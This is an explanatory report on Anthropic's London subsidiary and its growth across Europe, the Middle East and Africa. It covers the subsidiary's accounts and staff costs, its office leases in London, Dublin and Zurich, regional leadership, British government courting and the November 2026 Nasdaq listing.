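# Anthropic's London Office and Its Expansion in Europe, the Middle East and Africa

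## When did Anthropic set up in London, and how large was the office at first?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now its president. Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models (AI systems that answer questions, draft text and write computer code), and sells access to businesses and the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing in November 2026, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

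London is one of Anthropic's largest bases outside the United States. Like many companies, Anthropic runs Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA) as a single sales and management region. "EMEA has been central to our vision from the beginning," Daniela Amodei said in 2025, when Anthropic appointed a head for the region. The company's British subsidiary was small at first, with an average of six employees in its first year.

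### The company and the office

That subsidiary, Anthropic Limited, was incorporated on 19 January 2023, two months before Anthropic released Claude to the public. Companies House's *ANTHROPIC LIMITED*, its entry in the official register of British companies, lists it as a private limited company, number 14604577, that develops software.

The registration date doesn't show when Anthropic opened an office, because anyone can register a British company in a day or so for a small fee, and the company needs an address for official post but no desks or staff. Foreign firms often register early so they can hire people on British contracts and run a British payroll. The best evidence for the office itself is WIRED's April 2026 article *Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion*, which dates the opening of the first London office to 2023 without giving a month. The subsidiary had employees in 2023,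 which fits that date, but six people could also have worked from home or from rented desks.

Anthropic's first London office was likely at 107 Cheapside, in the City of London, the capital's financial district, but the available evidence doesn't confirm this. The company's registered office was on the building's ninth floor in 2025. CorpSignals' *Anthropic Limited*, a computer-generated company profile, counts 279 companies at the address and rates it as probably "virtual", meaning a place that receives a firm's letters and little else. However, CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic* (2026) put about 200 Anthropic staff there in April 2026. Both can be right, because a large building can hold a mailing address for hundreds of firms and a working office for one of them. CoStar is a property data company whose reporters follow tenants, so its account deserves more weight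 than an automated guess. Still, it may have taken the address from the register, and it describes 2026 rather than the period when the office opened.

Neither WIRED nor City AM, the London business newspaper that reported on the accounts, names the first employees or describes their jobs. Wages in 2023 averaged roughly £267,000 per employee, which suggests that the office employed senior engineers, researchers or managers and was unlikely to be purely administrative. The company's two directors both live in the United States, so their identities don't show who worked in London.

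British politicians turned their attention to AI in the same year. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Dario Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, at Downing Street to discuss the technology's risks and how to regulate it. In June OpenAI chose London for its first office abroad. It wanted to build teams there in research, engineering and sales, according to Ingham (2026) in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. This political interest may have encouraged the hiring that followed, but it cannot explain the decision to register, because Anthropic had registered its British company four months before the Downing Street meeting and OpenAI had registered its own in September 2022.

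### The accounts for 2023 and 2024

British companies must publish annual accounts, and Anthropic Limited's are the firmest evidence of the early operation's size. The first set covers a little over eleven months, ending on 31 December 2023, and the second covers all of 2024. The figures below come from City AM's *Anthropic*, an article on the second set. The last column divides the 2024 amounts by 43, the average number of employees.

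| | 2023 | 2024 | 2024, per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average headcount | 6 | 43 | |
| Wages | £1.6m | £12.3m | £286,000 |
| Share-based payments | £1.7m | £9.6m | £223,000 |
| Social security | £216,731 | £1.6m | £37,000 |
| Pensions | £36,313 | £380,976 | £9,000 |
| Total staff costs | £3.6m | £24m | £558,000 |
| Turnover | £5m | £29.5m | |
| Pre-tax profit | £500,919 | £2.6m | |

Anthropic Limited very probably had well over 43 people working in London by Christmas 2024, because 43 was its average headcount for the year. A company calculates this average by adding up the number of people it employed in each month and dividing by the number of months, so in a growing firm the average is lower than the year-end number, sometimes much lower. For example, if Anthropic Limited had employed 10 people in January 2024 and added six every month, it would have had 76 in December but an average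 of 43. Nobody outside the company knows whether it actually grew this way.

The payroll can also leave people out. Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice (UK, EU and CH)* (2025) covers contractors and agency workers as well as employees. It also allows for "employers of record" in some countries, which are outside firms that formally employ people on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic had less need of such arrangements in London than elsewhere because it had its own British company. Still, the headcount in the accounts includes only people employed by that company, so the number working in the London office may have been higher or lower.

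Britain remained a small part of Anthropic despite this rapid growth. According to Contrary Research, an investment research publisher, Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year. If that growth was fairly even, the company averaged more than 600 people over the year, and British staff made up about 7 per cent of the total. City AM also reported that OpenAI's British arm grew from 19 employees to 55 in 2024, which made it only slightly bigger than Anthropic's.

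### The £560,000 employee

Under a headline about "eye-watering sums", City AM divided the £24m of staff costs by the average headcount of 43 and got almost £560,000 per person. The calculation is correct, and average headcount is the right number to use because the costs also cover the whole year. But the result is the average staff cost per employee, which is not the same as a salary.

Only about half of it is wages. Another 40 per cent is share-based payments, an accounting charge for the shares or options that a company grants its staff. Accountants estimate what an award is worth on the day it is granted and spread that sum over the years the employee must stay to earn it. The company pays no cash when it records the charge. Anthropic was a private company throughout 2024, so its employees could not sell their shares on an exchange, and an award could turn out to be worth far more or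 less than the estimate.

Social security is the employer's contribution, which goes to the tax authority, not the employee. In 2024, British employers paid 13.8 per cent on earnings above £9,100 a year. Applying that rate to the wage bill alone gives a little over £1.6m, almost exactly the reported cost, which suggests that few of the share awards had yet turned into taxable pay.

That leaves average wages of £286,000, though a few high earners can pull up a mean. If five of the 43 had earned £800,000 each, the other 38 would have averaged about £218,000. The wages figure also includes bonuses. Advertised pay from the following year gives a rough check. Sifted's *Anthropic offers £340k to top AI talent in European hiring spree* (2025) found salaries of up to £340,000 on offer to leading AI engineers in London. An average of £286,000 is plausible for a staff with many such engineers, but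 it would be a poor guide to what Anthropic paid a recruiter or an office manager.

The staff bill grew nearly sevenfold between the two years because the number of people did, which City AM's language of soaring pay obscures. Staff costs per head were already about £600,000 in 2023. It is impossible to tell whether they then fell slightly or stayed level, since an average headcount of "six" could mean anything from 5.5 to 6.5.

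### Where the turnover came from

The £29.5m turnover probably came mainly or entirely from Anthropic's American parent, Anthropic, PBC, rather than from a thriving British sales business. City AM doesn't say who paid it, but three other pieces of evidence suggest it was the parent.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), in force from January of that year, a business that bought access to Claude contracted with the American parent, and the version introduced on 1 May kept this arrangement. By 17 September, British buyers using Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, contracted instead with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, the group's Dublin company, under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Bedrock customers. Later versions of the *Commercial Terms of Service* do the same for direct customers. British businesses do not sign with Anthropic Limited under any of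 these versions. The terms are not conclusive on their own, because they leave out consumer subscriptions and large customers can negotiate their own contracts.

The costs are harder to explain away. Taking the pre-tax profit from the turnover leaves total costs of about £26.9m in 2024, of which staff accounted for £24m. Less than £3m remains for everything else: rent, travel, equipment, professional fees. Running a large language model for paying customers takes a great deal of expensive computing, and a company with £29.5m of Claude sales would have had to pay for it somehow. (The same sum caps what Anthropic Limited can have spent on its office that year, and for 2023 the remainder is only about £0.9m.)

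Profit also tracked costs closely, at about 11 per cent of them in 2023 and just under 10 per cent in 2024, while the business grew almost sixfold. Such a steady ratio is rare when a company sells a new product, but common when a subsidiary charges its parent on what accountants call a cost-plus basis. The subsidiary does research, engineering or marketing for the group, bills the parent for the cost of the work, and adds a fixed margin so that it shows a taxable profit in the country where it operates.

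OpenAI's British subsidiary carries out research and development and charges it to the American parent, according to the accounts that Ingham summarises. The subsidiary attributed its growth in turnover to the expansion of its own sales, marketing and research. Anthropic Limited probably works in a similar way. If so, its turnover measures how much Anthropic spent on its British staff and is almost no guide to how much British customers spent on Claude. The rise from £5m to £29.5m would then reflect the same growth in staff as the hiring figures. Only the note on turnover in Anthropic Limited's accounts could confirm this.

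### After 2024

Companies House set 30 September 2025 as the deadline for the 2024 accounts, nine months after the year's end. The 2025 accounts were due by 30 September 2026 under the same rule, but no press report appears to have covered them by early December, and the latest reported figures are for 2024.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 give some idea of what Anthropic's may show. Ingham reports an average of 110 employees and staff costs of £258m, or about £2.3m a head, up from a total of £60.7m the year before. Share awards made up £168m, nearly two thirds of the 2025 total. As an AI company's valuation rises, each new grant of shares adds more to its reported costs, and investors valued Anthropic at $183bn by September 2025. A large jump in its British cost per employee would therefore not be surprising, and the new figure would be even less of a guide to salaries than the £560,000 was.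 The 2025 figures should also include new arrivals such as the founders of Humanloop, a London software start-up, who joined that August.

Anthropic had about 200 staff in London when it leased a much larger building there in April 2026, according to CoStar News. WIRED implied the same number by describing the new building's 800 places as four times the current headcount. The more than fourfold increase from the 2024 figure of 43 overstates the pace of growth, because 43 is an average over a year of rapid hiring and 200 is a count at one moment. Starting from the 76 people in the example above, the office would have grown to a little over two and a half times its size in sixteen months.

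## How did Anthropic build its EMEA organisation?

Anthropic opened a base in the European Union in 2024 and a research office in Switzerland in early 2025, then hired sales managers for the region and added offices in France, Germany and Italy. It had about 75 staff in Europe in April 2025. A year later, separate estimates for London and Dublin added up to at least 300.

| Office | Opened or announced | Main purpose | Reported size |
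|---|---|---|---|
| London | Opened 2023 | Research, engineering and sales; runs EMEA North | About 200 staff in April 2026 |
| Dublin | Opened 2024 | EU base; sales, operations, finance, legal, engineering | About 100 staff in March 2026; 21,000 sq ft office announced |
| Zurich | Opened early 2025 | Research | About 20 staff in November 2026; lease reported for about 150 workplaces |
| Paris | Announced November 2025 | Sales, policy and partnerships; runs EMEA South | No figure given |
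| Munich | Announced November 2025 | Sales, policy and partnerships | No figure given |
| Milan | Announced May 2026 | Work with Italian companies and developers | No figure given |

All six offices are in Europe. Anthropic appears to have no office in the Middle East or Africa, although its EMEA region includes both. Managers in London cover Israel, and managers in Paris cover the rest of the Middle East and Africa.

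### Dublin and Zurich

Anthropic made Claude available in Europe in May 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic ramps up European expansion with fresh hiring spree*. It opened its first EU office, in Dublin, the same year. Britain had left the EU in 2020, so Anthropic's London company could not give it a legal base in the EU.

Business Post's *Anthropic follows rival OpenAI with Irish operation* quotes a spokesman who hoped that Ireland would be Anthropic's "lead establishment" in the EU. The phrase probably refers to data protection law, under which a company with its main establishment in one member state deals mostly with that country's regulator on cross-border matters, instead of with each country's regulator separately. Anthropic's Irish company also signs the contracts with British and other European business customers.

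The Irish Times reported in April 2025 that Anthropic's new business and operations teams would also work in Dublin. By March 2026 the company was advertising there for account executives (who sell to business customers), commercial lawyers and software engineers, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to create 200 jobs in Dublin by 2027* (2026).

RTÉ's *AI company Anthropic announces 200 jobs in Ireland* calls Dublin the company's European headquarters. That fairly describes Dublin's legal role, but could mislead readers into thinking that the region's managers work there. The two sales heads whose locations Anthropic has announced work in London and Paris.

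Anthropic opened a small office in Zurich in early 2025 to focus on research. Neil Houlsby, an AI scientist hired from Google DeepMind, led it. Google, Apple and Meta also have offices in the city, which gives Anthropic a large pool of engineers and researchers to recruit from.

### The hundred roles of April 2025

In April 2025 Anthropic appointed Guillaume Princen as Head of EMEA. He had joined the payments company Stripe in 2014 as its first employee outside the United States, and opened 12 offices over seven years there. He then ran Mooncard, a French company that makes business expense software. Anthropic also promised more than 100 new roles that year in sales, engineering, research and business operations, mainly in Dublin and London.

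Tech.eu's *US AI firm Anthropic beefs up European presence, creating 100-plus new roles* put the existing staff at about 75 across London, Dublin and Zurich, plus a few people working remotely. Filling the 100-plus new posts would have more than doubled that number.

The British accounts give only a yearly average for the London office's headcount, but the figure of 75 also helps narrow it down. In the previous section's invented example, steady hiring took London to 76 people by December 2024. That now looks too high, because all three offices together had about 75 people four months later. London therefore probably grew faster than the example implied to reach about 200 people by April 2026.

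Anthropic very likely met the target, and may have done so on time. In November 2025 it said it had tripled its EMEA staff over the previous year, without giving numbers. If it had 50 to 60 people there in November 2024, which is a guess, it had 150 to 180 a year later. The April plan implied about 175. By spring 2026, London and Dublin alone had about 300 people between them, which means Anthropic had added well over 200 in a year.

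### The targets of September 2025

On 26 September 2025 Anthropic named Chris Ciauri Managing Director of International. He had run EMEA for Google Cloud and Salesforce, the business software company, and most recently led Unily, which makes software for companies' internal communications.

The same day, Anthropic said it would triple its international workforce and make its applied AI team five times larger, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple international workforce as AI models drive growth outside US* (2025). The applied AI team helps customers set up large deployments of Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025). Neither target appears in the announcement on Anthropic's website.

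That announcement does mention "over 100 new roles" in Dublin and London, plus the Zurich office, but these are almost certainly the roles from April. The number and the two main offices are the same, and Anthropic described the roles as part of its EMEA expansion without calling them additional. Some press coverage made them sound like a new commitment. SiliconANGLE, for example, wrote that more than 100 of the people Anthropic planned to hire would join the three offices. Adding the April and September figures to get 200 would very probably count the same jobs twice.

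The tripling target is hard to check because Anthropic published no starting number and the deadline is unclear. Reuters included "this year" in a sentence covering both targets, while SiliconANGLE applied the year-end deadline only to the applied AI team. If Anthropic was measuring from January 2025, it might already have done much of the hiring by September.

Anthropic later said it had tripled its EMEA staff, which is consistent with the target but doesn't prove that the company met it. The figure covers the year to November and excludes Asia, where Anthropic was opening offices in Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru. No later figure for the applied AI team is available, so it is unclear whether Anthropic met the fivefold target.

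Growth on this scale was normal for Anthropic. The company grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its staff outside the United States very likely at least tripled over the same period.

### Who runs the region

Princen led the whole region for about seven months. In September 2025 Anthropic placed Ciauri in a leadership group under Paul Smith, its first chief commercial officer. The group also included Princen and the heads of Japan and the Americas. Anthropic described Ciauri as working "alongside" them, so it is unclear whether Princen reported to Ciauri or directly to Smith. Princen probably reported to Ciauri, because Ciauri's job covered all international business.

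On 7 November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a new structure that divided Princen's old territory among several people:

- Pip White became Head of EMEA North, leading sales in the UK, Ireland, Benelux, the Nordic countries and Israel from London. She had previously worked at Salesforce, Google and Slack.
- Thomas Remy became Head of EMEA South, covering France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, the Middle East and Africa from Paris. He had spent 11 years at Google Cloud.
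- Anthropic said it would name a third head for Germany, Austria, Switzerland, and Central and Eastern Europe.
- Princen took charge of start-ups, medium-sized companies and "digital native" businesses (those built around online services) across EMEA.

Anthropic did not name a new Head of EMEA, so the regional heads probably report to Ciauri, who reports to Smith. However, Anthropic's announcements give titles and territories but not reporting lines. White's start date is also unclear, but she had the job by 7 November.

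Princen stayed with the company in a narrower role. A photograph published with the Irish Examiner's *Claude owner Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* shows him beside Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, at the March 2026 announcement in Dublin.

The new structure divides customers both by region and by type of company. A start-up in London is in White's territory but also in Princen's group of customers. Most likely, Princen's team handles smaller and younger companies everywhere while the regional heads concentrate on large ones. Princen and the regional heads hold commercial posts, and there is no evidence that researchers in London or Zurich report to them.

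### Paris, Munich and Milan

Anthropic announced the Paris and Munich offices at the same time as the new managers. It described both offices as hubs for sales, partnerships and policy work. France and Germany are two of Europe's largest economies, and Anthropic already had customers there, including L'Oréal, Sanofi, BMW and SAP. It also agreed to support student and developer hackathons in both countries.

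Anthropic announced "plans to open" the Paris and Munich offices, but in the same text it said it now had offices in 12 cities, a total that is only correct if those two are included. Both had probably opened by March 2026, when The Irish Times listed them among the company's existing offices.

The Milan announcement followed on 27 May 2026. Anthropic (2026) called the office its sixth in Europe and put it under Remy, who was already selling to Italian companies such as the insurer Generali, the energy company Enel and the tyre maker Pirelli. Here too, Anthropic announced an opening in the headline but wrote in the text that it "will open" the office, so May 2026 is a more reliable date for the decision than for the start of work there.

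OpenAI had reached six European offices about eight months earlier, when it opened one in Munich, going by SiliconANGLE's count.

### How fast did EMEA revenue grow?

Anthropic cited demand as the reason for this expansion. In November 2025 it called EMEA its fastest-growing region and said that run-rate revenue there had grown more than ninefold in a year. The number of large EMEA accounts, those spending at a rate of over $100,000 a year, had grown more than tenfold. By March 2026 run-rate revenue growth had reached elevenfold, according to *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026) from IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investors.

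These figures don't show how much Anthropic earned in the region. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year, so a company with sales of $10m last month has a run rate of $120m even if it earned almost nothing before that. The March announcement blurred the difference by using "run-rate revenue" in its summary and just "revenue" in the main text, and RTÉ then reported an elevenfold increase in revenue. Anthropic gave no amount in dollars or euros with either multiple, and a large multiple is much easier to achieve from a small starting figure.

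EMEA's growth also looks less exceptional beside that of the whole company. According to the same announcement, Anthropic's total run-rate revenue was $14bn and had grown more than tenfold a year for three years. If EMEA grew elevenfold while the whole company grew slightly more than tenfold, the region's share of sales hardly changed. So although the figures are good evidence that Anthropic needed many more salespeople and engineers in Europe, they do little to show that Europe was becoming more important to it relative to other markets.

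### Larger offices in Dublin and Zurich

Dublin was the next office to expand. In December 2025 Anthropic was looking for about 25,000 square feet there over the next three to five years, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025). Three months later the company announced that it would move to a 21,000-square-foot space in central Dublin, six times the size of its existing one, and add 200 jobs by 2027. Advertised salaries for a senior software engineer were as high as €355,000.

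Anthropic had around 100 staff in Ireland at the time, according to *Anthropic, Business expansion in Ireland* (2026), a record from Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large changes in employment. The new jobs would therefore bring the total close to 300.

The floor space suggests that not all of them will have their own desk. Offices often allow about 100 square feet per desk, so the new building's 21,000 square feet would fit roughly 210. The old space was even tighter. It was a sixth of that size, or 3,500 square feet, which left 35 for each of the 100 staff. Many of them must have worked from home or elsewhere, unless the company had other space left out of the comparison.

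It is too early to judge whether Anthropic will meet its Dublin hiring target. Eurofound lists the hiring as expected to end on 31 March 2027, and the latest available headcount dates from the March 2026 announcement. Anthropic has granted €8.4m of share awards through its Dublin operation, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026), but the company's rising valuation makes that figure a poor guide to hiring.

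The reported expansion in Zurich is larger relative to the existing team. In November 2026 the Swiss newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic had leased about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, a former main post office. Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025), updated that month, adds that property specialists think the space would hold about 150 workplaces. Anthropic declined to comment. The property firm Colliers had already announced that it had let the same amount of space in the building to an unnamed international technology company.

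About 20 people on LinkedIn described themselves as working on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich, and around half had joined in the previous six months. This count misses people without a profile or in other kinds of job, but the gap between 20 people and 150 workplaces is too wide to explain that way. If the report is right, Anthropic has leased space for years of growth or plans to hire very quickly. The office would also be larger than the new one in Dublin, at about 27,000 square feet, for half as many people.

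The owner is still renovating the building, and the space should be ready in the first half of 2027, according to Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026). The reported rent of about two million Swiss francs a year is an estimate based on the advertised price of smaller spaces in the building.

### The planned consultancy with Hg

Anthropic may also expand in Europe through a company that it would only partly own. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic planned to set up an AI consultancy with Hg, a London private equity firm that invests mainly in software businesses. The consultancy would have offices in London and Berlin and launch by the end of the year, according to *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). The details came from unnamed people familiar with the plans, and both firms declined to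 comment.

The consultancy would place engineers inside client companies to help them build and deploy AI products. Anthropic's applied AI team does similar work, but a separate company could take on far more of it without adding to Anthropic's payroll. The consultancy would mainly target companies that sell software to other businesses, including some that Hg owns. Anthropic would invest its own money, and Hg would invest through the funds it manages. Anthropic has already set up a similar US business, Ode, with backing from investors including Blackstone.

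The consultancy's employees would work for an independent company, so they should not count towards Anthropic's London headcount. The consultancy's Berlin office would also not be Anthropic's seventh European office. Anthropic's own German base is in Munich.

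## Why did Anthropic take London space for 800 people in 2026?

Anthropic most likely took the space because its London staff had grown quickly and it expected that growth to continue. On 16 April 2026 it announced a new office with room for about 800 people, when it had just over 200 staff in the city. The British government was courting the company that spring, and some press coverage credited the government with the deal, but Anthropic appears to have signed the lease before the government's proposals became public.

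### The building and its landlord

The new office is in the Knowledge Quarter, the district around King's Cross, Euston and Bloomsbury where universities, research institutes and AI companies cluster. Anthropic didn't name the building, but CoStar News identified it the next day as 1 Triton Square, near Euston station. Anthropic is taking 158,000 of the building's 300,000 square feet. British Land and Royal London Asset Management jointly own the building, which is part of British Land's Regent's Place estate.

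Meta, the owner of Facebook, leased the building in 2021 and never moved in, according to Bisnow's *AI Firms Go On 375K SF London Office Leasing Tear*. In 2023 it paid £149m, about seven years' rent, to give up the lease. Meta had already found another company to take its place, but British Land wanted the building back because market rents had risen well above what Meta was paying. British Land then refurbished it for life science companies, with laboratories on the lower floors, and launched it in October 2025. By then demand from life science companies had weakened, and technology companies made up much of the shortfall.

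According to British Land's *Full Year Results for the Year Ended 31 March 2026* (2026), Anthropic already occupied 30,000 square feet on the estate, at 338 Euston Road, and the new deal was its sixth with the landlord. British Land also said that Anthropic had expanded its London space more than twentyfold in under a year, which implies that it started with less than 10,000 square feet.

CoStar News placed all of Anthropic's roughly 200 London staff at 107 Cheapside in the City, but many had probably moved to the Euston Road office by the spring. Its 30,000 square feet would hold 200 people comfortably, and its landlord would know whether Anthropic was a tenant.

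British Land's results don't give Anthropic's rent. For a rough comparison, the software company Databricks agreed in March to pay £14m a year for about 136,000 square feet in nearby Fitzrovia. At the same price per square foot, Anthropic would pay about £16m a year.

### How much growth does the space allow?

The 800 is the office's capacity, not a hiring target. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, said the office would give the company "the room to grow into".

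OpenAI, which had about 200 staff in London, announced a new office there the same week. It will hold 544 people and should open in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. CoStar News puts the new office at about 77,000 square feet, but Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised OpenAI on the lease, gives 88,500. In September, Business Quarter's *AI companies drive London office demand* (2026) gave 95,500. The law firm's figure is probably the most reliable for the original lease, and OpenAI may have taken more space since.

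The table compares the two London offices with others that Anthropic has leased or plans to move into. The New York staff figures come from TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*, a Chinese news item, and the other New York figures come from The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026).

| Office | Square feet | People | Square feet per person |
|---|---|---|---|
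| Anthropic, London | 158,000 | 800 (capacity) | 198 |
| OpenAI, London | 77,000 to 95,500 | 544 (capacity) | 142 to 176 |
| Anthropic, Zurich | 27,000 (reported) | 150 (estimated workplaces) | 180 |
| Anthropic, Dublin | 21,000 | 300 (planned staff) | 70 |
| Anthropic, New York | 466,000 | 1,000 (planned staff, end of 2026) | 466 |

If Anthropic used its London space as densely as OpenAI plans to, it could fit roughly 900 to 1,100 people. CoStar News concluded from the extra room that the company was "clearly planning rapid expansion". It probably is, but the gap between 200 staff and 800 places is much stronger evidence than the space per person. Companies can use spare floor space for meeting rooms, events or a canteen, and the two companies may count capacity differently. Space per person also varies far more among Anthropic's own offices than between its London office and OpenAI's. In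 New York it took an entire 16-storey building, far more than 1,000 people need, while its new Dublin office will probably be short of desks.

Neither Anthropic nor British Land has announced a move-in date. In September, Business Quarter still described Anthropic as having "agreed to take" the space, which suggests it had not yet moved in. There is no newer figure for Anthropic's London headcount. A full London office would hold 800 people, about 15 per cent of the 5,300 Anthropic employed worldwide at the end of September 2026.

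If Anthropic's London office grew as fast as the whole company has since the end of 2024, it would go from 200 people to 800 in about 17 months, by around September 2027. But a company can sign a lease and never move in, as Meta did in the same building.

### Talent, customers and neighbours

Landlords, ministers and recruiters mostly say that AI companies are rushing to London for its skilled people. "It's all about talent," Mike Wiseman of British Land told CNBC. Wiseman has a commercial interest in saying so because his company lets offices, but Anthropic's pay offers support the point. In April 2026 it was advertising engineering salaries of up to £630,000, according to City AM's *Tech firms sign for 400,000 sq ft of London office space*. That is nearly double the top figure Sifted found a year earlier, though the jobs may not be comparable. Anthropic would be unlikely to pay so much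 in London if it could easily hire the same people for less elsewhere.

But research can't account for the whole office. About 60 of Anthropic's 200 British staff were researchers, according to the *Financial Times*. The rest included engineers and people who sell to and support customers, and White gave their work as a reason for the expansion. "Europe's largest businesses and fastest-growing startups are choosing Claude", she said, "and we're scaling to match." Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in the region makes this believable.

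Some of the demand reported that week came too late to have influenced the lease, because Anthropic must have been looking for space well before then. The company was about to give British banks access to Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software, and White called contact from chief executives in recent days "significant", according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*.

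Anthropic chose this part of London partly because it is near other laboratories. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the British AI companies Synthesia and Wayve all have offices in the area, as do University College London and the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre. Staff can change employers without changing their commute, which makes it easier for the companies to recruit from one another. Staying in the area was also practical, because Anthropic already had an office on the estate and its landlord had space to let in a large, newly refurbished building when central London had very little good office space available.

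Tax is a weaker explanation. Rowan Wilkinson, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, said Britain's lower corporation tax attracts technology companies entering Europe. But Britain's main rate is 25 per cent, well above Ireland's, and Anthropic already signs its contracts with European businesses through its Irish company.

### Did the British government win the deal?

The government's interest grew after a dispute in the United States. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company had refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The designation restricts how other military suppliers can work with Anthropic. A federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional, but an appeals court upheld the Defense Department's designation in September,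 and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Dario Amodei within days of the designation. He praised Anthropic's "steadfastness", asked for a meeting and offered to help it expand in the city, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*.

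On 5 April the *Financial Times* reported that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy, had drawn up proposals of its own. They ranged from a larger London office to a dual stock listing, in which Anthropic's shares would trade in both London and the United States. The prime minister's office backed the work, and officials planned to present the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May. One person familiar with the discussions called a dual listing "the dream" but thought it unlikely, according to National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*. Peter Kyle, the business secretary, played down the idea and said the government's strategy was about talent.

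Anthropic announced the office eleven days later. In *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*, Quinn took this as a sign that "Labour's efforts are paying off". Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called the expansion "a vote of confidence in British expertise and vision" but did not claim credit for it.

The timing is evidence against a strong government role. A company usually needs months to find a building of this size, agree terms and settle the lease, so eleven days is far too short. British Land also counted the letting in its financial year to 31 March, so Anthropic had very probably signed before the *Financial Times* published its report. The plan to present proposals in late May could hardly have caused a lease signed two months earlier. Officials may not have known that Anthropic had already agreed to the larger office they wanted to suggest.

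Anthropic's expansion at Regent's Place was also well under way before the dispute, with five earlier deals. When 1 Triton Square launched in October 2025, British Land (2025) said it was negotiating with several possible tenants and had let space to 11 AI-led businesses since April. It didn't say whether Anthropic was one of the possible tenants, but Anthropic was growing quickly on the same estate.

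The dispute may still have sped up the deal. In March British Land listed five completed deals at 1 Triton Square, which together were less than half the size of Anthropic's, so Anthropic's was not among them. If that list was complete, Anthropic signed later in the month, after the Pentagon's designation and probably after Khan's letter. With new enemies in Washington, Anthropic might well have become keener to finish negotiating in London. In *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026), Wilkinson thought the dispute could have accelerated the expansion, and she asked whether the expansion was a political signal to the Trump administration. But she thought talent and economics would probably have led to it within a few years anyway.

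### The May visit and the stock listing

*Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Amodei was due to go on to another part of Europe, but his trip was shortened to one or two days in Britain. His schedule included a private gathering at an Oxfordshire mansion with about 50 chief executives of large European companies. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister and now an adviser to Anthropic, also attended.

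Most of Anthropic's other leaders were also in Britain that week. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic lands in London* that the company held its first European event for software developers in London and that co-founder Jack Clark lectured at Oxford. Neither Olson nor Nolan mentions a meeting with ministers, so it is unclear whether Amodei heard DSIT's proposals in person.

The dual listing did not happen. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus said it had applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, the New York stock exchange popular with technology companies, and its cover mentioned no London listing. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November, after Anthropic raised a record $81.3bn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic could still add a London listing later, but Britain has missed the initial share sale, which would have brought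 its stock market the most attention.

### Effects on London's start-ups and offices

American AI companies may hurt nearby British start-ups by bidding up rents and, more seriously, pay. Dan Hyde, who runs the recruitment firm Erevena, warned that the American companies' expansion was making it harder for local start-ups to hire the best people, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups*. Few young companies can match a £630,000 salary, and Anthropic can also offer shares that now trade on a stock exchange.

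The effect on office space is harder to measure, partly because property firms disagree about which tenants count as AI companies. Knight Frank, a property consultancy, found that AI companies leased 661,068 square feet in London in the first half of 2026, up from 500,000 in all of 2025, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI's office land grab*. The Next Web gives only 211,000 for 2025. By Knight Frank's count, Anthropic's lease made up almost a quarter of the first-half total.

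AI companies didn't create the shortage of top London offices, though they accounted for as much as a third of central London lettings in the second quarter of 2026, according to Business Quarter. By then, less than 1 per cent of the best offices in the City and West End were empty, compared with a long-term average of 7 to 8 per cent. West End rents had risen 68 per cent in six years, mostly before AI companies began renting on a large scale. Banks and law firms want the same buildings, and developers have started fewer new ones because of high construction and borrowing costs.

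Most start-ups don't compete for 158,000 square feet in a refurbished tower. Rents on some older London offices have fallen by up to 19 per cent, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper, so a young company willing to take a worse building may find a bargain. Mike Prew, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, warned that job losses from AI could hurt landlords by causing a slump like the one after the dotcom boom, when rents fell 30 per cent.

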